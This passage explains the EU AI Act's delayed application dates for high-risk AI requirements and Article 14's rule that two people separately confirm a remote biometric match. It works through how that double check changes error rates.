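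Under the original Act, these requirements would apply to uses such as hiring and credit starting August 2, 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices starting August 2, 2027. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

Article 14 is strictest about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones, and their errors are independent, then requiring both to agree means they will reject 19% of correct matches instead of 10%, and accept 4% of false ones instead of 20%. If they tend to accept the same false matches, the second person adds less protection but still adds to labor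 costs.
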